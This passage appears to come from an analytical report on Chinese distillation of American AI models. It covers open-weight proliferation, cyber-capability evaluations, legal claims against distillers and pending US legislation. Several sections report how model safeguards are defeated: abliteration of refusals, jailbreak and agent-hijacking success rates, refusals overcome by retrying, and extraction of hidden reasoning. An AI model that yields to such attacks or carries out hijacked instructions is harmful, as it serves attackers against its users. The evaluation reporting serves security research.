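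The fear is that a Chinese company will distil an American model's skills and publish the resulting model, which criminals or hostile states could then run privately. Refusal training offers little protection because users can find and suppress the internal pattern associated with refusing, a technique called abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its own safeguard tests of open-weight models as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse them.

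*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open model GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four months on 70 short hacking tasks, the same lag CAISI found. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed.

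The longer tests include The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI also report that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven of 10.

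A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If K3 succeeds 10 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

One success in 10 is a very rough estimate, however, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. The test network also had no active defenders. In a well-run company, the first few failed attempts would probably raise an alarm.

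Open models can make repeated hacking attempts cheap. UK AISI calculated that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier in hacking, so many of those attempts would probably stall at the same difficult step.

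If a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, software companies have perhaps four to seven months to use that model to find and repair such flaws before an open model can find them too. This gap may change, because American models improved unusually quickly at hacking in April 2026. UK AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will make the same jump.

Open release also has large benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier. A small company can adapt the model to its business, pay only for computing and know that the developer can't change or withdraw it. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of UK AISI's. A ban on releasing open models would deny honest users these benefits to prevent harms that a minority might cause.

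American companies also publish model weights, and Chinese military researchers have used them without needing to distil anything. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three institutions described turning Meta's Llama 2 13B into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' leading research body, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and the company told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was unauthorised. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that Meta had few ways of enforcing those terms because the model was public.

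The proliferation argument therefore applies to all capable open-weight models, regardless of their origin or how they were trained. Distillation matters to this argument only if it makes a dangerous capability openly available sooner. If distillation saves a Chinese developer three months, defenders have three fewer months to prepare, but nobody has measured how much time it saves. Evidence of harm is also scarce. The attackers Hunt.io found used DeepSeek V4 Pro, but SC Media doesn't specify whether they ran their own copy or paid for DeepSeek's service, which DeepSeek could have cut off.

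### Why a student may copy skills but not refusals

American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, screen traffic with classifiers, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. The classifiers and monitoring run on the companies' servers, so a distiller can't copy them by saving a model's answers.

Refusals are only text, so a distiller could copy them, but it has little reason to. Suppose a company wants to improve its model's coding. It sends Claude 100,000 programming problems and receives 99,800 solutions and 200 refusals. It discards the refusals as failed answers and trains its model on the solutions, which contain no examples of how to refuse. Training on new examples can also weaken refusals that the model learned earlier. Just Security cites academic and industry research suggesting that distillation can erode safeguards in this way, but gives no measurements.

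Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so if Claude refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the distiller gets no explanation to train on. General skills are harder to hold back, because a model that learns to find and repair software bugs also learns much of what an attacker needs.

In September 2025, CAISI compared the safeguards of three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some tests used a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. Others used agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an e-mail. The first and third results below come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and the second comes from Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn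 Researchers* (2025).

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to send out two-factor login codes after a hijacking attack | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Average likelihood of following a hijacker's instructions | 12 times as high (R1-0528) | — |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In an earlier test by Cisco, the network equipment company, DeepSeek's model did even worse, blocking none of the harmful prompts. American models also varied a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86 percent of the prompts and Google's Gemini 64 percent, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

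Ticong notes that CAISI ran models from their weights rather than through the developers' own services. The DeepSeek results therefore show what someone who downloads the model will get, without any filters on DeepSeek's website. Openness alone can't explain the result, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. If all four American models took the jailbreak test and counted equally, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused every one, compared with 94 percent for R1-0528.

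Later Chinese models have mixed results. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. But the model never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks in 10 ExploitBench tasks without giving an openly malicious reason. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. The American models had their outside classifiers on in these tests, while GLM-5.2 relied on its training alone, as it would on a user's own server.

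UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times.

American agencies have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI of distilling American models. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 resists public jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 did, which suggests that distillation is not the main cause of weak safeguards. If it were, the three companies' models should all be weak in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the tests were not identical and nobody outside the companies knows how much American output went into each model.

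Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, Ticong reports. Huawei was able to add safeguards regardless of what R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek could have done the same before releasing it. The evidence therefore suggests that weak safeguards result more from developers' priorities than from distillation, although a developer that saves money by copying another company's skills also avoids paying for that company's safety work.

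To find out whether distillation strips away safeguards, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with Claude's answers and the other with answers written by people, and then give both the same safety tests. Without such a comparison, the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

Some critics reject the whole concern as hypocritical. A commentary carried by LexisNexis points out that American companies supply the US military, and concludes that the argument about lost guardrails "collapses". This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that American safeguards keep AI out of warfare, but military contracts don't make it any safer for a model to help an anonymous user with a pathogen.

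### Military research and military systems

The best evidence of Chinese military distillation comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. In July 2026 Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a study of such papers, and Reuters published a related review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline. Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen further military-linked cases. Three cases name both the institution and the American model:

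| Institution | American model | What the researchers did | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Trained a domestic model on its summaries of software code | Summarising code inside military networks |
| North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry | Claude 3 Haiku | Generated training data for a text classifier | Monitoring and moderating social media |
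| Xidian University, with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police | InstructGPT | Collected eight answers to each question and corrected weak ones by hand | Improving a smaller model's reasoning |

The case of Unit 96941 shows why a military would want to distil an outside model. The researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, because using one would mean sending the material to another organisation's servers. A small model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries could run entirely on their own network. They found no significant difference between its summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. MyJoyOnline describes the unit as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, but Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based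 missiles.

None of the three projects gave China a capability it could not have obtained elsewhere. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and by the time the unit's paper appeared in 2025, free models could do the same job at least as well. Cheung replies that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after the researchers finish it, so the papers show the least that China can do. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the newer, unpublished work contains.

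The papers closest to battlefield use show the least connection to American companies. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could run it onboard and identify targets without a radio link. Others at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations at sea. Reuters names no American teacher model in either case, so the researchers may have shrunk models of their own. Similarly, most of the surveillance work that Cheung found, such as face recognition in street cameras, appears to start from Chinese models.

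Some of Cheung's other examples don't support his argument. He cites researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China as evidence that Chinese scientists try to hide distillation. But their paper is about federated learning, in which many participants train one model together, as its title and his own note show. The researchers used distillation to disguise tampering with that shared model, not to hide the copying of an American one. Three of the study's notes also list papers that don't match the passages they accompany. These faults don't undermine the cases of Unit 96941 and the North University of China, which Reuters also reported, but the Xidian case comes from Cheung's study alone. Cheung concludes that distilling Western models is problematic but "not decisive".

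Chinese military researchers have also begun to treat distillation as a threat. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to prevent others from using a model's public answers to reconstruct its abilities.

Showing that a military uses a system requires a delivered product, a deployment or an account of its performance in service. Purchasing notices come closer to this than research papers do. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images, and another notice requested a DeepSeek-based control system for groups of unmanned vehicles. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes the PLA as "experimenting" with language models. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters saw a dozen PLA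 notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, but could not verify all the notices that Jamestown had collected. BusinessWorld reported that Reuters also could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 request for AI-powered robot dogs.

These notices suggest an indirect route from American models to China's military, in which DeepSeek improves its own model by distilling an American one and the PLA buys a system built on DeepSeek's model. There is good evidence that Chinese companies collected answers from American models and that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models. But no one has shown that the copied answers made a difference to any military task. A DeepSeek model trained without them might translate documents or sort images just as well.

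### What military-civil fusion requires

American officials often fill that gap by pointing to military-civil fusion, China's national strategy for sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian organisations and the armed forces. It works mainly through contracts, research funding and joint laboratories. Just Security cites a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related PLA contracts, which found that the strategy creates regular routes from commercial laboratories into military and intelligence work. But the strategy doesn't legally require every company to hand over every model.

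Other Chinese laws do give the state power to compel companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the government to requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. A Chinese AI company would find it very hard to refuse a demand under either law and could not expect an independent court to protect it. The state could use these powers to obtain a company's technology, but their existence is not evidence that it has done so in a particular case.

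US officials say DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to Just Security, so the company may not have needed any pressure. A company's willingness matters less for open-weight models, since a PLA unit can download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's published models without asking. Compulsion would matter more for obtaining closed models, customers' data and the help of engineers who know how to adapt a model to a military task.

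## Whether training on another company's model is theft

American officials often describe distillation as theft. In September 2026, law enforcement and intelligence officials said that Chinese companies had copied American laboratories' intellectual property, as Rozen and Vicens reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026). Training on a model's ordinary answers probably isn't theft under current US law, because the provider doesn't own the answers and the distiller never takes the model. The provider has a better case when a distiller lies to get access.

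Suppose a company in Wuhan opens accounts with an American AI provider under false names. The provider's terms exclude customers in China and forbid anyone to train a competing model. After the company has collected 300,000 answers, the provider identifies it, closes its accounts and tells it not to return. The company opens new accounts under other names, collects another 700,000 answers and trains a rival model on all one million. At 3,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the company pays the full price of $45,000 for the answers.

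The provider could bring five main claims. One of them uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law.

| Claim | What the provider must prove | Remedies | Problem in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A contract, its own performance, a breach and resulting harm | Damages, sometimes an order to stop | A Chinese court must agree to enforce the judgment |
| Copyright infringement | A valid copyright and copying of protected expression | Damages, an order to stop copying | US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done wholly abroad |
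| Trade-secret misappropriation | A valuable secret, reasonable protection, and acquisition or use by improper means | Damages, the company's gains, an order to stop; prison in criminal cases | The training records are in China |
| Unauthorized access (CFAA) | Access without authorization and at least $5,000 of loss | Damages, an order to stop; prison in criminal cases | China and the US have no extradition treaty |
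| Fraud | A deliberate lie, reasonable reliance on it and resulting harm | Damages, sometimes punitive; prison for wire fraud | The people behind the false names are hard to identify or arrest |

### Contract

The breach of contract is easy to show. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers click to accept the terms, and courts routinely enforce such agreements, according to *License to Distill* by Variant, an investment firm that favours distillation as a check on the power of the largest laboratories. But a court might refuse to enforce the clause about training.

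The Wuhan company's best defence would be pre-emption, the doctrine that federal law overrides state law on certain subjects. State law governs contracts, while copyright is federal. If a company could use standard terms to stop everyone from copying material that copyright leaves free, it would in effect be writing its own copyright law. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that AI companies forbid using their models' answers to compete with them, even though they disclaim ownership of those answers. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected a similar attempt by the social network X, which had sued the data company Bright Data for copying posts that belonged to X's users.

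Most courts, however, have let contract claims proceed, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. The provider is also in a better position than X because the Wuhan company paid for a service rather than just reading a free website.

Anthropic has argued for pre-emption in its own defence. Reddit sued it for scraping the site in breach of Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copyright. On 30 March 2026 the judge sent the case back to state court, finding that each claim involved something more than copying. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, and Anthropic has raised pre-emption again in state court. If other judges adopt the same reasoning, the ruling will help Anthropic sue companies that distil its models.

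Access terms, which require customers to give accurate account details and forbid them to bypass the provider's protections, are less vulnerable to this defence. But the provider must show harm from the breach itself. In the X case, the judge dismissed the access claim because the only adequately described harm came from the copying and sale of data. The Wuhan company paid the full list price of $45,000 for its answers. The provider loses more when customers move to the rival model, but that loss comes from the training.

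The company could also argue that the ban on competing models violates antitrust law. A provider can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts look more closely at a seller that makes every customer promise not to compete. In 2024 a federal court allowed a case about similar conditions on LinkedIn's API to proceed. The company would have to show harm to competition across the market, which is difficult while several American providers and many open-weight models compete.

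A company that buys a model's answers from a transfer station may have no contract with the model's provider. Lawfare describes agents who recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. The person named on an account opened this way may never have heard of the company that uses it.

On the Wuhan facts, the provider would probably win on the access terms but might recover little money. Its claim about training is worth more but less certain. Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024 that no model developer had gone to court for damages or an order to enforce such terms. In a related dispute, the legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi Technologies in November 2025 over the use of licensed data for generative AI. Proskauer reports that on 18 December the court denied Alexi emergency access to updated data because its claims of harm were too speculative. The ruling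 did not settle whether the licence's restrictions were enforceable.

### Copyright

The provider probably has no copyright in anything the Wuhan company copied. A valid copyright would solve the problem of resellers, because the provider could sue people who had never accepted its terms.

US copyright law requires a human author. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt is not enough to make someone the author of a model's answer, as Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) explains. A federal appeals court confirmed the need for a human author that March, in a case about an AI-generated picture. Some scholars argue that the people who program and train a machine can be involved enough in its work to count as authors. Even if a court agreed, OpenAI assigns any rights it has in an answer to the customer, and so does Anthropic if the customer obeys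 its terms.

The provider might claim instead that the answers are adaptations of its model's weights or training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone owns copyright in weights, because an automated process sets them and copyright does not protect a method of operation. Most of the training data belongs to other people. A collection can have its own copyright if someone selected its contents creatively, but taking everything available on the internet is not creative.

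Even if the provider held a valid copyright, the company it sued could claim fair use, which allows some copying without permission. American AI companies rely on this defence too. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, although Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. The provider's best precedent is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, in which a court rejected fair use in February 2025 for a start-up that had copied legal summaries to train a competing research tool. But people had written those summaries, and the judge limited the ruling to AI that does not generate content. An appeal was pending in August 2026.

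The copyright claim would therefore very likely fail. A Chinese court might not uphold it either. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but it treated the user, not the model's developer, as the author. By that reasoning, any rights in the million answers might belong to the Wuhan company.

### Trade secrets

A model's weights and training methods are valuable secrets that providers guard carefully. The Wuhan company has only answers that the provider would send to any customer who asked. Federal law allows people to study a product they obtained honestly and work out how it was made. It doesn't allow them to obtain secrets by misrepresentation, so the false names probably count as improper means. But the provider would have difficulty identifying a secret that the company acquired.

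Lawyers disagree about how far an insurance case, *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), helps the provider. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up an individual quote. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* argues that a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers this very unlikely because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

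Sokhansanj has the better argument about ordinary answers. Each quote came from the secret database, so someone who collected enough of them could rebuild a large part of it. A million answers from Claude don't reveal Claude's weights, and a model trained on them has different weights. The court also relied on the fact that the bot collected far more quotes than a person could. One person asking a question a minute would need about eight working years to collect a million answers. But providers sell API access for automated use, and a large business might lawfully buy that many answers in a month.

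Hidden reasoning is different, because providers keep it from customers. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would change if distillers could obtain full private reasoning, but saw no evidence that they were doing so. In September OpenAI described a campaign to extract encrypted reasoning, and its later tests showed that the extraction could work. If the Wuhan company's million answers include hidden reasoning, the provider has a much stronger claim over that part. Encryption is good evidence that the provider took reasonable steps to keep the reasoning secret.

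Judges have already considered related claims. In 2025, OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its competitor Doximity, alleging that Doximity had used fake healthcare credentials to extract the hidden instructions that guide its model. On 15 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. That suit concerned former employees, not distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received what the employees took.

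The provider's logs would show that the Wuhan company received the answers. The company could say that it used them only to test its own model, since testing also requires many carefully designed questions. A trade-secret claim can succeed on improper acquisition alone, but the provider would need evidence of use to recover the profits from the rival model.

### Computer access and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly about how someone enters a computer system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to look at information does not break this law by looking at it for a forbidden purpose. Training a rival model on another model's answers is therefore not a violation of the CFAA in itself.

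The ban makes the provider's case much stronger. The Wuhan company can argue that the provider admitted it, even if under a false name, for the first 300,000 answers, but it can't argue this for the 700,000 it collected after the ban. In scraping cases, courts have accepted that someone who returns to a password-protected service after a ban, including through fake accounts, lacks authorization. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials to get protected records from a state website.

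To sue under the CFAA, the provider must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Some courts require harm to the computer system, while others accept the cost of investigating the intrusion and improving security. If those costs count, a few engineers' work could reach $5,000 within a week. The provider would then probably win its claim over the 700,000 answers, but its damages would be based on the cost of the investigation, not the value of the rival model.

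A fraud claim covers all one million answers, because the company lied about its identity from the start and the provider would otherwise have refused to serve it. The harm is again small if the company paid full price, but easier to prove if it posed as a university to get free access. The provider must also have relied on the lie, which would be hard to argue if it knew who was behind the accounts and left them open to watch the campaign.

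Prosecutors could charge the company's staff with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying in electronic communications. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove the defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss. The contractor in that case had lied to win public work but had done the work. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property.

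### Enforcement in China

Variant calls the American companies' claims against Chinese laboratories "a right without a remedy". If the Wuhan company ignored the lawsuit, the provider could win by default but would still have to find assets a court could seize. Chinese courts have enforced a few American money judgments since 2017, but they can refuse to enforce one if they think it would harm China's public interest.

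The American provider may also be unable to get the Chinese company's training records as evidence, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. An American judge could hold the missing records against the company, but that would not show how much the answers from the provider's model had improved the company's own.

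A lawsuit is more promising against a large corporate group with American customers or foreign subsidiaries, since it has assets outside China. A start-up that operates only in China can ignore a judgment more easily, if its managers are willing to stay out of the United States.

### The charge of a double standard

Critics have accused OpenAI of hypocrisy since January 2025 because it trained its models on other people's work without asking. Lawsuits over such training have continued, and in June 2026 publishers sued several AI companies in New York, saying that "not a cent" of the value of the companies' products had gone to the publishers. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* points out that, on the same day, news broke that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of illicitly using Claude to train a model.

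American companies also train on each other's models. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first said that AI companies generally distil one another's models, then that xAI had done so to some extent, Semafor reported.

Some American developers now build on Chinese models too. Hsiao's July 2026 report for DIGITIMES, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, described prominent US developers making products based on Chinese open models. Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Variant cites the Inkling model from the American start-up Thinking Machines as another example.

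In the University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek*, statistician Ambuj Tewari responds to the charge of theft by saying that distillation is normal if the teacher model's licence permits it, but that OpenAI's terms forbid it. This is a good answer for Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to train on its answers, so an American company that does so has DeepSeek's permission.

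Other Chinese licences have conditions. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to negotiate a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. An American company that ignored this condition could hardly complain about distillers who ignore Anthropic's terms. Moonshot's licence may also be hard to enforce if nobody owns copyright in model weights.

If Anthropic's accusations are right, American companies that build on Kimi may also benefit indirectly from answers that Moonshot took from Claude. If those answers contain a trade secret, a company that uses them could be liable under trade-secret law if it knew or had reason to know that they were obtained improperly. Beck Reed Riden asks whether this could include a start-up that innocently builds on a distilled open model. After the public accusations of 2026, a large company would have trouble claiming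 it had no reason to suspect Moonshot.

Tewari's reply is much weaker for the books, articles and forum posts in American training data. The writers generally gave no licence, and Reddit says its terms forbade what Anthropic did. If training against the owner's wishes is wrong, so is much American training. If it is acceptable because the law allows it, a Chinese company can make the same argument for training on answers that nobody owns.

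American companies could point to two differences between distillation and their own training on other people's writing. First, a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot does not usually replace a novel. This distinction is reasonable for novels but weaker for news and reference works, because people may read a chatbot's summary instead of the original. Second, distillers used false identities. But American companies have also faced serious complaints about how they obtained training data. Reddit alleges that Anthropic bypassed the site's technical safeguards and misrepresented its own compliance, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was about pirated books.

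The double-standard charge is strong against anyone who says that training without permission is always theft, but it doesn't excuse the Wuhan company's false accounts. OpenAI's treatment of authors doesn't give a Chinese company the right to deceive OpenAI, and the deception doesn't benefit those authors.

### The word "attack"

Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because it links a standard research method with account fraud. In Interconnects, he proposes calling the Chinese companies' conduct "jailbreaking or abuse" instead. He worries that the term will make ordinary distillation look criminal and lead to rules that hurt American academics and small companies, who use the method all the time. The Olmo models he helps build are distilled from both open and closed models. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" in the report where it accuses three Chinese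 companies of "distillation attacks".

Providers have also enforced their terms selectively. Interconnects wrote that by February 2026 they had taken no action against smaller model builders over distillation. This makes it harder to argue that every breach of the training clause is a serious wrong, though it doesn't prove that the providers consented.

If an American start-up opens one account in its own name, buys a million answers at full price and trains a competing model on them, it breaks the provider's terms, and the provider can close the account or sue. But the start-up has not lied to anyone or evaded a ban. The Wuhan company trained its model in the same way, but it also used false names and returned after the provider had banned it. Those acts would be wrong even if it had used the answers only to repair its own software. It is also wrong to use someone else's identity documents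 or break through protections to get a model's hidden reasoning.

Lambert's alternative, "abuse," has its own weakness, since it could also describe a spammer and leaves out the competition that the providers are trying to prevent. "Unauthorized distillation" is clearer because it names both the method and the missing permission. But it applies to both the honest start-up and the Wuhan company, so anyone who accuses a company of fraud still needs to say what the fraud was.

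## What the US government has done about distillation

The US government can punish a Chinese company without proving theft in court. It can restrict American exports to the company, or freeze its American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have used either power in response to distillation. Officials had publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models and advised American companies on how to defend against it. Members of Congress had introduced two bills that could lead to penalties, but neither had become law.

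### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). In it, Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models, using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The resulting models fall short of the originals, and he did not claim otherwise, but they let foreign companies offer comparable products at much lower cost, as The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026) explains. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo names no companies.

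Kratsios promised that the administration would tell American AI companies about the distillers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate with each other, work with them on best practices for defence, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

These measures have no legal force outside the government. A memo from a White House adviser to agency heads can't make distillation illegal or penalise DeepSeek, and a promise to explore penalties doesn't oblige anyone to impose one. Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot in July and the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory in September have no legal force either. The advisory partly kept the first and third commitments by naming six companies, describing their methods and recommending defences. The fourth commitment had produced no visible result by then.

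The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called the memo a meaningful first step, but its *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that Kratsios did not connect distillation with chip exports, address chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, or specify which legal powers the administration would use against distillers. BIS has since restricted rented computing, but the administration still has not publicly chosen a penalty for distillation.

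### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. It would require the government to investigate distillation and decide whether to put the companies responsible on the Entity List.

The bill calls unauthorized distillation a "model extraction attack". It defines this as extracting the capabilities of a closed, American-owned model without permission in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must involve getting around the owner's access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. Moonshot's alleged use of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, mentioned in the joint advisory, would not count because that model is open-weight.

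The bill also covers foreign resellers that knowingly give barred users access to closed models. This could include a transfer station in Hong Kong, but not an American reseller. The bill exempts services that only disguise users' locations to let them reach the internet for free expression.

The bill sets these deadlines, counted from the day it becomes law:

| Deadline | Required step |
|---|---|
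| 180 days | Complete an assessment of who has distilled American models and who has sold them access |
| 210 days | Report to Congress, publish advice on defence, and vote on additions to the Entity List |
| Every year for three years | Send Congress an updated report |

Huizenga's original text assigned the assessment to the State Department, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee reassigned it to the Commerce Department. The assessment would have to cover the distillers' methods, any help they received from foreign governments, and the economic and security effects. Commerce would have to consult the American companies that say they are victims, although they could decline to take part.

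The government would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of companies and individuals that it found had carried out or directed such attacks in the past year. The list would carry no penalty of its own. The one-year limit could exclude some companies accused in 2026. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the government finished the assessment on the last permitted day, 30 June, Xiaomi's alleged campaign of March and April 2026 would be too old to count, while those of Alibaba and Moonshot, which allegedly ran through July 2026, would only just qualify.

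The bill leaves the Entity List decision to the End-User Review Committee, the panel of agencies that already decides on additions. The committee must decide by majority vote, but the bill doesn't require a particular outcome. Even an approval may not lead to a listing, because the bill sets no deadline for BIS to act on it. An agency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek before the Trump administration held back the listing.

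The provision on the vote also seems badly drafted. As introduced, it refers to entities identified as having attacked "after the date of the completion of the assessment". Read literally, this excludes every campaign reported so far and gives the government 30 days to identify a new one before the vote is due. IAPS takes the provision to cover every entity the assessment identifies, which is probably what the sponsors meant.

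Finally, under the bill, the President "may" impose blocking sanctions on the companies the assessment identifies, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American financial sanctions. The bill exempts humanitarian aid and intelligence work, among other things.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. On 5 August, four senators, two from each party, introduced a similar bill (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). Like the House bill, it would publicly expose foreign distillers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass the House bill (*The Case for Distillation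 Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

Supporters of H.R. 8283 hoped to add it to the annual defence authorization bill. This was the most promising route because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and lawmakers often attach other measures to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it contained three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Four days earlier, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, had named the three bills that Congress was attaching. Neither article mentions distillation. H.R. 8283 therefore appears to have been left out, although reporters could have missed a smaller provision in a text of more than 4,000 pages.

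If so, it must become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The executive branch could act without a new law because BIS can already add companies to the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, BIS had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer for distillation. Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, but BIS added it for work that the agency said advanced China's military modernisation.

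### What each penalty would do

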